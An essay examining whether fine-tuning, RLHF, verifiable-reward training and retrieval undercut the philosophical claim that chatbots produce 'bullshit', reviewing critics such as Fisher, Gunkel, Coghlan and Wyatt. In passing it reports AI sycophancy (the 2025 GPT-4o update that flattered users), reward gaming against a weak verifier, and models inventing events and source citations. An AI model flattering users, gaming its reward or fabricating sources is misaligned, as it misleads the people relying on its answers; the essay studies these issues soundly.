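# Whether fine-tuning and retrieval undercut Michael Townsen Hicks's bullshit thesis

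## The bullshit thesis and the methods meant to make chatbots accurate

In June 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, published "ChatGPT is bullshit". The paper is about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs produce text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Most people call their false statements "hallucinations". Hicks, Humphries and Slater reject the word because it suggests a system that tries to report the world and sometimes misperceives it. They prefer "bullshit", which they use in the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech whose producer is indifferent to whether it is true.

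Developers try to make chatbots accurate by training them on good answers, rewarding them for passing tests, and connecting them to search engines, databases and calculators. Is a chatbot still indifferent to truth if developers train it to be correct, or if it looks things up before answering? Hicks, Humphries and Slater hold that connecting a model to a database does not make it concerned with truth, but several critics disagree. The answer depends on what indifference to truth is and what each method does to a model.

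### Frankfurt's liar and bullshitter

Frankfurt (2005), in *On Bullshit*, an essay first published in 1986, explains bullshit by contrast with lying. A liar must think he knows the truth, since he wants his audience to believe something else, and he has to fit a good lie around what he takes to be the facts. A bullshitter picks statements that suit his purpose, whether or not they are true. Frankfurt describes a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance because he wants the crowd to think him a patriot. He has no particular wish to change anyone's beliefs about American history.

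Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing but is still a counterfeit because of how it was made. So a speaker can score well on a test of facts and still be bullshitting. Nor does a mistake prove that a speaker is bullshitting, since honest people also get things wrong.

Frankfurt gives two accounts of what makes something bullshit, and they do not quite fit together. The first comes from an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein. His friend Fania Pascal, in hospital after having her tonsils out, told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over, and he replied with disgust that she did not know what such a dog feels like. As Frankfurt reads the story, Wittgenstein objects that Pascal is not even trying to describe her state correctly. Frankfurt calls this "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit.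 Later in the essay he adds a positive condition to this negative one, that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about his enterprise and "misrepresents what he is up to".

Hicks, Humphries and Slater point out that Pascal was surely not trying to deceive Wittgenstein about her knowledge of dogs. Nor do advertisers who associate cigarettes with brave cowboys generally hide what they are doing, though Frankfurt counts advertising among the classic cases. The authors' solution is to treat bullshit as a genus with more than one species:

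- *Bullshit (general)* is any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
- *Soft bullshit* is bullshit that the speaker produces without any intention to mislead the audience about what he or she is up to.
- *Hard bullshit* is bullshit that the speaker produces with that intention.

### The verdict on ChatGPT

"ChatGPT is bullshit" states with certainty that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and argues for this by cases. If ChatGPT has no intentions, then trivially it does not intend to convey truths. If it has intentions, the paper argues, they must match what its makers designed it to do, which is to produce text that readers cannot tell from human writing. It would then aim to convince rather than to be accurate. An obvious objection is that a rock would be a bullshitter too, since a rock cares about nothing. The paper replies that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces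 text and appears to make statements.

Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead, and Hicks and his co-authors offer two ways to attribute one to ChatGPT. The first is that a process much like artificial selection shaped the program to imitate human speech, and some philosophers ground intentions in functions of that sort. The second is to adopt what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, attributing goals to a system because doing so helps to predict it. Either way, ChatGPT would misrepresent itself by passing for a speaker with beliefs and an agenda. Hicks and his co-authors admit that these views of mind are controversial, and say only that ChatGPT *may* be a hard bullshitter. They add that somebody, whether program, maker or user, is attempting to deceive the reader. The linguist Mark Liberman, who agrees that language models have no motives, used the phrase "Frankfurtian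 bullshit by proxy" in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a Language Log post on the paper.

Better training affects the two halves of the argument for soft bullshit differently. If a model has no intentions, more accurate output will not stop it from producing soft bullshit unless the training somehow gives it intentions. If its intentions follow from its design, then what developers now select for matters a good deal, and next-word prediction is only the starting point. The paper discusses databases, tools and step-by-step reasoning, but it does not mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method most closely associated with ChatGPT's success.

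### Predicting the next word

Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, gives the example of a model that receives the words "I knocked my pencil off of my" and might assign a probability of 50% to "desk", 10% to "table", 5% to "notebook" and almost nothing to "legislate". The software adds one of the likelier candidates to the text and repeats the calculation. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks.) The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Training produces a base model by running through an enormous quantity of text and adjusting the weights at each point so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable.

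Suppose someone asks, "What is the capital of Canada?" The answer is Ottawa, but it is easy to guess Toronto, which is larger and better known. A base model may not answer at all. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on training language models, describes how such a model can respond to a question about the capital of France with more questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions usually follow one another in its training text. If the model does name a Canadian city, it will probably name Ottawa, since people have written that Ottawa is the capital far more often than they have written that another city is. The truth therefore influences the model's answer indirectly, through what people have written.

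That influence is weak for obscure facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that when a model cannot distinguish plausible falsehoods from facts, the ordinary statistics of training will lead it to produce some of them, so these errors need no special explanation.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a base model further, changing its weights. In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair instructions with good responses and train the model to predict each response token by token. This adjusts the weights in the same way as the earlier training but uses different text. Training on our question paired with "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" makes that reply more probable, and training on many thousands of such pairs makes the model reply to questions in general instead of extending the list.

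Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the effect by comparing two models. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through fine-tuning and the later stages below, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both outputs included the right name, and the difference was mostly in form. Lambert describes supervised fine-tuning as teaching format and the basics of following instructions.

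At this stage, only the developers' choice of demonstrations favors correct answers. If they had written "Toronto" in their example, the same procedure would have made "Toronto" more probable just as effectively.

### Rewarding approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on its own responses instead of example answers. Training adjusts the model's weights according to how highly each response scores. The scores come from human preferences through a three-step process.

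People first compare answers. An annotator sees a question with two responses and chooses the better. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict such choices by giving every response a number. The usual assumption, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, is the Bradley–Terry model, on which the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

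P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance is about 73%. Finally comes the optimisation. The language model generates responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximise is

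expected reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

In our example, an annotator might compare a bare "Ottawa" with a friendly paragraph on Toronto, its lakefront and its role as the seat of government. An annotator who knows or checks the answer will choose Ottawa, but one who does neither may well choose the paragraph, and the reward model will then score similar answers higher. RLHF rewards approval, which often goes together with truth, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* credits the method with significant gains in truthfulness. But human raters also prefer responses that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its review of why models produce falsehoods.

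An update to ChatGPT shows how rewarding answers that people like can differ from rewarding accurate ones. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updated its GPT‑4o model on 25 April 2025, adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them into impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's early assessment was that the new signal was one of several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding this behaviour in check. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. A model trained on such feedback could easily learn to agree, wrongly, with someone who writes, "Toronto is the capital of Canada, isn't it?"

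### Rewarding correctness

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a test. A program compares the response with a known solution, or runs code the model has written to check whether it works. *DéjàQ* (2026) states the objective formally. It has the same form as the one above, expected reward minus a penalty for drift, except that the reward is now 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails.

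Verma explains the update in a common version of the method, group relative policy optimisation, in which the model attempts the same question several times. If four attempts at our question give Ottawa, Toronto, Toronto and Ottawa, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The algorithm subtracts the average, 0.5, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, also 0.5 here, so the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. It then makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. If all four attempts had been wrong, every value would have been zero and nothing would have changed. The method can therefore strengthen a correct answer only if the model already gives it sometimes.

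Suppose every annotator believed that Toronto was the capital of Canada. RLHF would push the model towards Toronto, while training against an accurate answer key would still push it towards Ottawa, however appealing the answer that named Toronto. In this sense, training against an answer key rewards correctness, which gives defenders of chatbots an argument that RLHF does not.

The program may still check the wrong thing. One that only looked for the word "Ottawa" would pass a list of every city in Canada. In one of Verma's own runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A reward of 1 or 0 also gives no credit for admitting ignorance. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues criticize most benchmarks for scoring models this way, and the same arithmetic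 also applies to training.

Many questions also have no answer key. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives matching answers in mathematics and executing code as the standard cases of verifiable rewards. Developers have since moved into domains where only part of an answer can be checked, and there they score responses against written criteria, or rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which studies this practice, observes that taste comes into play in such domains, which means that approval again affects the score.

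### Changing what the model has in front of it

Retrieval augmentation changes the model's input but leaves its weights alone. Software uses the user's question to search a collection of documents or the web, then adds the passages it finds to the input alongside the question. The model then predicts the next token as it always does. With an encyclopaedia entry on Ottawa in the input, "Ottawa" becomes a much more probable continuation than it was from the question alone. A retrieved page that named the wrong city would make that city more probable in the same way.

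In tool use, the model starts the process by generating a request in an agreed format, such as a search query or a sum for a calculator. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. One search is enough to find the capital of Canada, but harder questions require a decision about whether the results are good enough. Developers can train a model to use its tools, so its weights can affect what is added to its input.

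Verma did this in both ways described above. He began with supervised fine-tuning on records of experts who searched, found too little, searched again and only then answered. The model imitated the form of those records, but on a real question it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. He then rewarded a small model, with four billion weights, for the quality of its final answers. It beat Search-R1, a previously published search agent, on some benchmarks and lost to it on others.

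### How developers combine the methods

Most current chatbots are made with more than one method. Lambert describes four stages in the training of DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made checkable-answer training famous in 2025. Its developers first fine-tuned it on over 100,000 examples of reasoning, then put it through a long run of reinforcement learning on checkable problems, then fine-tuned it again on some 800,000 examples, and finally trained it with a mix of checkable rewards and reward models of human preference. Reinforcement learning took only about 5% as much computing as the original next-word training, though that share has been growing across the industry. In 2026, several developers train multiple specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning, and then train a single model to reproduce their skills.

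*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* calls training on checkable rewards the method of choice for reasoning, but preferences are still used in training. OpenAI's 2025 account of how it trains ChatGPT describes the same order of stages, from base model to supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. In the last stage, the company combines signals from many sources. Correctness is one of the things it considers, along with whether the answer is helpful, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

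## Why the authors hold that accuracy fixes leave the thesis standing

Hicks, Humphries and Slater discuss accuracy fixes near the start of their paper, where they object to the word "hallucination" and have not yet defined bullshit. If chatbots erred by misperceiving their sources, the natural remedy would be to give them real sources. The authors argue that developers have tried this and failed, because the models "are not designed to represent the world at all".

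### Training on a database and consulting one

A developer can train a model on a database or give the model access to it. Suppose the database is a gazetteer that lists Ottawa as the capital of Canada. Training on the gazetteer changes the probabilities of the words the model produces, so its text becomes more like the gazetteer's. The authors say this makes the model more likely to reproduce the entry on Ottawa but does not ensure that it will.

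Supervised fine-tuning does make a model more likely to answer correctly without guaranteeing that it will, but this doesn't show that the model is indifferent to truth, as the authors need it to. Memorising a gazetteer has the same effect on a pupil, and nobody infers from this that the pupil is indifferent to geography. The authors have a better argument in the fact that this kind of training rewards a model for resembling a text, even where the text contains misprints.

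A model that consults the database turns the user's question into a query and builds its answer from the reply. The authors point out that the model may write the wrong query or misinterpret the reply. They trace the bad queries to the fact that the model writes a query as it writes everything else, by estimating what text of that sort looks like. Even an error-free tool, such as a calculator, is therefore of little use when the model sends it the wrong sum.

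This account fits the tools of 2023 better than later ones. Developers can now reward a model for the final answers its searches lead to, which makes useful queries more probable. Such a model still predicts tokens, but it has been trained to produce queries that work rather than ones that merely look right.

### The Wolfram Alpha test

The authors' evidence about calculators comes from a test of GPT-4 connected to Wolfram Alpha, a program for mathematical computation that also holds large stores of scientific data. Davis and Aaronson (2023), in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, wrote 105 original problems at high-school and college level and ran them between June and August 2023. They marked the output by hand. The problems fell into three sets:

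- 32 "arbitrary" numerical problems, such as the angle between Sirius and the Sun as seen from Vega. GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha scored 8.25.
- 53 problems that need no calculation, such as what an astronaut on the Moon sees during an eclipse. It scored 30.7, where random guessing would have earned 22.6.
- 20 numerical problems of more natural interest, some of them fairly advanced. It scored 14.3.

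GPT-4 did slightly better overall with a different plug-in that let it write and run Python code, scoring 58 out of 105 against about 53.

Many of the failures were the kind Hicks and his co-authors describe. In one problem, GPT-4 called Wolfram Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War and then gave up, although it could state the date without any plug-in. In another, Wolfram Alpha returned an exact fraction with a 1,521-digit numerator and a 1,522-digit denominator, and GPT-4 could not estimate its value and did not ask for a decimal. Some of its requests were pointless. In one, it supplied the formula for force and asked for the force, and Wolfram Alpha returned the same formula. At other times, GPT-4 did not use the tool when it should have. For example, it worked through a compound-interest problem in text instead of running a short program, and got it wrong.

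Hicks, Humphries and Slater summarise Davis and Aaronson's tests by writing that Wolfram Alpha improves ChatGPT "moderately" on simple mathematical questions. Davis and Aaronson themselves judge that the plug-ins significantly enhance GPT-4, and many of their problems are not simple (one is to find the chance that a random 100-by-100 matrix over a two-element field is invertible). But they admit that they ran few tests on GPT-4 alone, so neither "moderately" nor "significantly" is based on a measured improvement. They call the absolute scores meaningless in themselves, because their choice of problems was arbitrary.

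One of their observations bears more closely on indifference to truth. GPT-4 could sometimes detect that a plug-in had returned a nonsensical or physically impossible answer, so it did not simply continue from whatever text it received, but it could seldom identify the cause or recover. Whether this is the beginning of checking is disputed, and the philosopher Sarah Fisher, in her reply to the paper, reaches the opposite verdict on Wolfram Alpha.

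### The drug-information study

The authors also write that models connected to search engines or databases are still fairly likely to give fake information unless they receive very specific instructions. The study they cite does not support this. *Comparative Analysis of Drug-GPT and ChatGPT LLMs for Healthcare Insights* (Lysandrou, Owen and colleagues, 2023) compares ChatGPT with two versions of Drug-GPT, a product of the researchers' own company, Talking Medicines. Drug-GPT retrieves social media and message board posts by patients and health professionals, then uses GPT-3 or GPT-4 to answer from those posts.

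The comparison used only two prompts, one asking for three challenges of living with atopic dermatitis and the other for the main themes in health professionals' talk about diabetes. Lysandrou and colleagues found all three systems relevant and accurate, and the two with a database more specific. They warn about hallucinations in general terms and chose settings meant to reduce them, but they report no fabrication by the database-linked systems. A company's two-prompt test of its own product is weak evidence for any conclusion, and its results, if anything, count against the claim that Hicks and his co-authors cite it to support.

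The study does illustrate a different limit of retrieval. Drug-GPT drew on what people had posted online, and Lysandrou and colleagues describe its answers as factual because they stem from real experiences. One answer repeated a forum writer's estimate that the drug acarbose lowers progression to diabetes by 20–25%. Retrieval can ensure that somebody wrote this estimate, but its accuracy still depends on the person who wrote it.

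### The doubt about step-by-step training

The authors note that OpenAI planned to improve accuracy by training models to reason step by step. They object that this takes a lot of resources, doubt that it will completely solve the problem, and add that the result may be "some broader form of AI" rather than a large language model.

They cite *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI. It compares two ways of training a reward model, the network that scores a language model's responses. In outcome supervision, the reward model learns from whether the final answer is right, which a program can check. In process supervision, it learns from people who mark every line of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers collected about 800,000 of these marks on 75,000 solutions to math problems.

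The resulting reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these together. A solution whose four steps have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.10 scores about 0.09, so one step that is probably wrong gives the whole solution a low score. For each test problem, a version of GPT-4 wrote many solutions and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. This method solved 78.2% of 500 problems. On questions from recent examinations, which the models could not have seen in training, process supervision reached 72.9% and outcome supervision 63.8%.

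Lightman and colleagues trained a model to judge reasoning. They did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions, which they left as a later step. They also stress the high cost of human feedback, so Hicks and colleagues were right to call the method expensive. But the human raters judged whether each step was correct and reasonable, not whether it sounded convincing. "ChatGPT is bullshit" cites this work only as another attempt to reduce errors, and does not consider what it means to select answers on the basis of such judgments.

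The authors' doubt has proved to be a poor forecast. In September 2024, three months after their paper appeared, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason before answering. In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, Davis (2024) gave it the same 105 problems, this time without Wolfram Alpha. It solved 24 of the 32 arbitrary problems, 48 of the 53 that need no calculation and 18 of the remaining 20, for a total of 90. GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha had scored about 53. The problems and answers had been online for a year, but Davis doubts that this explains much of the gain. He compares o1-preview to a strong mathematics or physics student with Wikipedia and a calculator, whereas the 2023 systems had reminded him and Aaronson of a middling undergraduate.

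Taken literally, the forecast was only that such training would not *completely* solve the problem, and that was correct. Most of the remaining errors involved spatial reasoning, but one did not. Asked how many total lunar eclipses took place between Jules Verne's death and the first Moon landing, o1-preview listed dates that it attributed to NASA's eclipse page. Davis found that they bore no relation to NASA's dates. This error by the more accurate model is a very strong example for defenders of the bullshit thesis.

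The remark about "some broader form of AI" is also hard to apply to reasoning models, which still produce text token by token and which developers still call language models. Reserving the term for systems trained only to predict text would exclude the chatbots people use, including ChatGPT, from the thesis. The authors make the remark in passing and do not rely on it. If they did, no improvement could count against them, because any model that acquired a concern for truth would by definition no longer be a language model.

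### What would remain if the fixes worked

The authors make an empirical claim, that the fixes fail, and a conceptual one, that a model with a database is still not trying to convey what the database contains. They argue that models use the data "to make their responses more convincing", and would do so even if every response were correct. Similarly, a student who copies facts out of an encyclopaedia purely to impress an examiner may write an essay with no errors and not care whether it is accurate.

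Davis's results damage the empirical claim but not the conceptual one. But the authors do not always separate the two. They write that we should not be too surprised when these models make false assertions, since nobody designed them to transmit information. In their conclusion, they say the inaccuracies *show* that a chatbot is bullshitting, even when it is right. If errors are evidence of indifference, then a sharp fall in errors must weaken that evidence. The authors could avoid this problem by not relying on error rates, as Frankfurt's account allows, but their whole case would then depend on what the models are designed to do.

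"ChatGPT is bullshit" quotes Chirag Shah and Emily Bender, who wrote in 2022 that nothing in the design of language models equips them for arithmetic or reasoning about time. Shah and Bender describe the training task as predicting words given their context. That fully describes the training of a base model, but it leaves out much of the training of a model that developers have rewarded, over a long run, for solving arithmetic problems correctly. The paper's statement that where ChatGPT tracks truth, it does so "indirectly, and incidentally" also overlooks this later training. Truth-tracking is incidental when it comes from imitating people who are mostly right, but it is much harder to call it incidental when the training selected for correct answers.

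The authors also make an argument about users that depends more explicitly on accuracy. They call ChatGPT a "bullshit machine" partly because of the people who use it. They argue that a student who cared about truth would not write an essay with a program notorious for inventing its sources. This argument becomes weaker as the program improves. Someone who cares about truth might reasonably consult a chatbot that links to real documents, and then read the documents.

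### The argument by cases

Hicks and his co-authors argue in their paper that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, making it more accurate does not change this. Humphries, a co-author, puts the point more strongly in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, an undated recording made after the paper, saying that language models are minimally soft bullshitters because "definitionally, they cannot care about the truth". On that view, experiments on accuracy are irrelevant, since even a model that never made a mistake would fall under the definition.

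A rock also lacks concern for truth. The authors reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text and appears to make statements, but this difference is not enough by itself. A weather station that prints "It is 12 degrees outside" has no intentions, yet its sentence is meaningful and appears to state a fact. Few people would call the printout bullshit, because engineers built the station so that its output varies with the temperature.

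"ChatGPT is bullshit" also argues that ChatGPT functions to convince readers of the "truthiness" of its statements (the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for seeming true), and that its design makes attempts at bullshit succeed in a way that the design of pens and dictionaries does not. This excludes both the rock and the weather station, but it relies on what the makers designed the thing to do, which developers can change. The argument that seemed immune to any improvement in training is therefore immune only as long as the authors don't answer the objection about the rock.

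Design matters even more if ChatGPT has intentions. The authors infer its aims from its "basic architecture", which is meant to find a likely continuation of a text. They grant that true sentences are often likely ones, since people are right more often than chance, but reply that a human bullshitter can also be right more often than chance. This is a good reply for a base model. The premise about design needs restating for a model trained on checkable answers, because developers have selected it for being right, whether or not the right answer was the likely continuation. Several critics use the authors' own appeal to selection against them.

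Hicks and his co-authors could reply that on a mathematics test, being right is the best way to be convincing. Aiming at truth and aiming to convince then predict the same behaviour, so a high score is not evidence for either over the other. Cases where the predictions differ are more useful. If a user insists that Toronto is the capital of Canada, a model has a reason to agree if it aims to convince, but not if it aims at truth. So if ChatGPT has intentions, experiments could partly test the authors' claim about what they are.

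Training may also produce a system with no single aim, because developers reward correctness where they can check it and approval in many cases where they cannot. In their argument by cases, Hicks and his coauthors treat the question of what ChatGPT is designed to do as though it had the same answer for every subject.

### The missing stage of training

Hicks and his co-authors describe the training of ChatGPT as next-word prediction with feedback on whether the prediction was correct. They do not mention RLHF, although two of the works they cite do. Lysandrou and colleagues list it among the things that turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT, and Lightman and colleagues say that the base GPT-4 model they started from had not been trained with it. The omission matters because an argument about what ChatGPT is designed to do has to account for the training that distinguishes it from its base model.

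A commenter on the forum LessWrong made this objection in a discussion that began about three weeks after the paper came out. The commenter thought the authors were wrong about soft bullshit, because to predict the next word a base model has to track both what is true and what the writer believes. The commenter agreed with them about hard bullshit but thought their reasons were wrong, because the evidence that ChatGPT manipulates its readers comes from research on tuned models, which the authors don't discuss. That research includes findings that tuned models flatter users and game rewards. On this view, fine-tuning undercuts the paper's argument by making the model more of a bullshitter.

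The authors came closest to addressing accuracy fixes in July 2024, in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. They write that human trainers refine a model's predictions "by judging whether the outputs constitute sensible speech", and that nothing about the process checks whether the text is true. This account of RLHF is incomplete, since an annotator who knows that Ottawa is Canada's capital can prefer the answer that names it. It would be wrong if applied to training against an answer key, where checking the answer is the whole procedure. The authors discuss neither that kind of training nor search in the article.

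Their other remarks since the paper are just as general. Humphries doubts that language models are approaching human-like intelligence, but holds that it would in some ways be worse for them if they were. They would then really intend to pass their text off as a person's, which is hard bullshit. Slater, in *Truth, Verification and LLMs*, another undated recording, warns students that a language model is no source for truth "because it is not verifying things with the real world". He makes no exception for models that can search. His warning fits a model that answers from its weights alone. A chatbot that runs its own code and reads the error message has tested its work against something other than its own predictions, though searching the web tests it only against what other people wrote.

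## The case that checking and fine-tuning make models sensitive to truth

Slater's complaint that language models do not verify anything resembles the test Fisher (2024) proposes in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*. Fisher agrees with Hicks, Humphries and Slater that chatbots can bullshit, but thinks suitable checks would stop them. Other critics do not require each answer to be checked. David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan, and separately Andrew Routledge, think it misleading to call a model indifferent to truth if its answers tend to follow the facts.

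### Fisher's test

Fisher first raises a doubt about soft bullshit. Hicks and his co-authors treat indifference as the absence of an attitude, so anything without attitudes is indifferent to truth. Fisher grants this, but points out that their definition also requires a speaker. On the standard view, nobody says anything without the right intentions. The wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach may spell "hi", but neither has said anything. If ChatGPT has no intentions either, it says nothing, so it cannot be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

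She does not excuse chatbots on this ground. Unlike the wind, a chatbot produces text that takes the place of an answer in a conversation, as its makers intended. She therefore defines *mindless bullshitting* without reference to mental states, as answering a factual question without having assessed whether the content is true. Her definition exempts stories and poems because users do not expect them to be true.

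Fisher looks for a verification procedure rather than a speaker's attitude. She asks whether "available information that would confirm or refute the content" constrains a system's output. A base model that correctly predicts "Ottawa" as Canada's capital still fails this test, because next-word prediction does not compare the resulting sentence with anything.

A check could come after the model drafts an answer or before. In a late check, software compares the draft with existing online content before the user sees it, then removes whatever looks anomalous or marks it as doubtful, much as people say "I'm not sure, but…". In an early check, the system identifies a question as factual and, instead of answering by free prediction, might return a list of links, quote a source word for word, or pass a calculation to other software.

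Fisher's real-world example of an early check is the Wolfram Alpha plug-in. If a user asks how far apart two cities are, ChatGPT reformulates the question, Wolfram Alpha computes the distance from the cities' coordinates, and ChatGPT includes the result in its reply. Fisher holds that ChatGPT is no longer bullshitting when this happens, though she acknowledges that the process sometimes fails, as Davis and Aaronson found. She takes the same view of retrieval augmentation when the system presents a retrieved proposition instead of generating one freely.

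Fisher's standard is deliberately low. The answer need not be true, and the sources need not be good, because people who rely on poor evidence are not bullshitting when they repeat what they have come to believe. Even a system that checked its answers and released only the false ones would meet the standard. Fisher compares such a system to a liar, which preserves Frankfurt's contrast between lying and bullshitting.

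Hicks and his co-authors answer that the model writes its query to Wolfram Alpha by prediction, as it writes everything else. This is not a serious problem for Fisher, because even when a person chooses search terms out of habit, the results can still constrain what that person goes on to say.

The final reply is more of a problem because the model predicts that too. When software quotes a gazetteer verbatim, the model cannot garble the entry, but in ordinary retrieval augmentation the model writes the answer itself. The retrieved documents influence that answer, so information does constrain the output. However, Fisher's definition requires an assessment of the content, and nothing here assesses the finished sentence. A final check that compared each sentence with its source would meet both requirements.

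Fisher's tolerance of poor sources is also questionable. In *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up*, Slater describes a Google AI summary that cited Berkeley geologists as recommending that people eat at least one small rock a day. The claim came from The Onion, a satirical website. If the system retrieved the joke and passed it on, it was badly informed but not bullshitting by Fisher's test. However, a person who checks a claim treats the source as evidence about the world, and can notice that The Onion prints jokes. Comparing a sentence with other text takes account of truth only if something has sorted the reliable text from the rest, so checking seems to include some attention to reliability.

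### John Major and the pond

In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the British prime minister from 1990 to 1997, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT wrote that at a garden party in the summer of 1992 Major stepped too close to the edge of a pond, fell in and came out soaked and smiling, which endeared him to the public. When she entered the same prompt in November, ChatGPT replied that no such incident was documented and that she might be misremembering.

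It seemed to Fisher as if ChatGPT had begun checking its answers. In a footnote she concedes that it probably had not, since other users were still getting false accounts from the same or similar prompts. The change could have been due to chance, because ChatGPT's word selection is partly random and one prompt can produce different answers on the same day. OpenAI may also have fine-tuned the model in the meantime to deny events that rarely or never appeared in its training text. Fisher uses the example only to show that such a safeguard is possible.

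If fine-tuning produced the November answer, the model made a factual claim, "There is no record of this," without consulting any record. By Fisher's definition, it would still have been bullshitting, as it was in October, even though the November answer was correct. Fine-tuning alone therefore cannot make a model pass her test, however accurate the model becomes, because it changes the weights in advance and adds no check on the answer.

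This is stricter than the standard we apply to people. Someone who learned at school that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, and says so without looking it up, is not bullshitting, because the assessment took place years ago. A defender of fine-tuning could argue that training against an answer key is also an assessment made in advance. But this would stretch Fisher's definition, which concerns the particular content the model issues, and the answer key may not have covered the question a user asks.

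Reasoning models are harder to classify. Such a model may redo a sum by a second method and discard its first result, which looks very much like an assessment. But o1-preview's invented NASA eclipse dates show that a model can also appear to check something without doing so.

### Judging the text instead of the process

Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) would rather stop asking how the model arrived at its answer. In *Output first*, a talk on the dispute, Wyatt finds three reasons for this in their paper.

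Gunkel and Coghlan agree that language models sometimes produce bullshit. But models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. If indifference makes text bullshit, and these models are not indifferent, then Hicks and his co-authors cannot explain why even the models' worst answers are bullshit. Gunkel and Coghlan can, because they look for flaws in the text itself, such as "falsity, exaggeration, illogicality, damning shallowness, and pseudo-profundity".

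Their second reason is that comparing the model to human bullshitters treats it too much like a person. A human bullshitter does not care about the truth but could, whereas it is highly contentious whether a language model could.

Finally, they want an account on which not every output is bullshit. Wyatt gives two examples. ChatGPT, asked for five recent articles on deflationary theories of truth, lists five that do not exist. Claude, asked to review a draft like a hard-headed referee for the journal *Mind*, finds real flaws that the writer had missed. Hicks and his co-authors must call both outputs bullshit, which is a natural description of the list but an odd one of the review.

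Wyatt does not consider these reasons decisive, since a more sophisticated account of the process might deal with the objections about fine-tuning and selectivity. Fisher's is arguably such an account, because it classifies only unchecked answers as bullshit.

The best answer to the point about fine-tuning is that a bullshitter can be accurate, like a student who copies from an encyclopaedia only to impress an examiner. But that example works because the student has motives as well as a record of accuracy. If a language model has no motives, it is less clear what calling it "indifferent" to the truth adds to a description of how its answers vary with the facts.

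Gunkel and Coghlan do not work out their alternative in detail, so Wyatt tries to, starting from work by Florian Cova. In one example, a tourist in Nice points at random to a dish on a menu. The waiter calls it "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", but the dish is sardines in oil. The name is bullshit, even though it tracks the dish well enough that a diner used to such menus could guess roughly what was coming. A model can likewise track the truth and still produce bullshit.

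For Wyatt, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. Wyatt defines bullshitting as carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. Neither definition mentions concern for truth, and both make training directly relevant. Wyatt imagines asking two models when Sally Hemings, a woman enslaved by Thomas Jefferson, was born. One was trained only on medical articles and taught to answer every question, so it is disposed to produce bullshit here. The other was trained on a wide range of texts about early American history and taught to answer only when it has information on the topic, so it is not disposed to produce bullshit here.

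A drawback of Wyatt's definition is that honest mistakes can count as bullshit. A witness who sincerely names the wrong street sends the police to the wrong place. If her statement furthers no aim of their inquiry, it is bullshit. Frankfurt meant his concept to distinguish her from someone who doesn't care which street it was. Hicks and his co-authors could fairly object that Wyatt uses their word for a different concept. Still, his definition identifies something that a person relying on a chatbot needs to know, namely whether a statement furthers the aims of their inquiry.

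Fisher and Wyatt disagree even about simple cases. When asked for the capital of Canada, a fine-tuned model might answer "Ottawa" from its weights alone. Fisher must say that the model is bullshitting, but Wyatt would not call the answer bullshit, because it tells the user what they wanted to know. If a model instead looks up the capital, finds an inaccurate page and repeats "Toronto", Fisher would say that it is not bullshitting, but Wyatt would call the answer bullshit.

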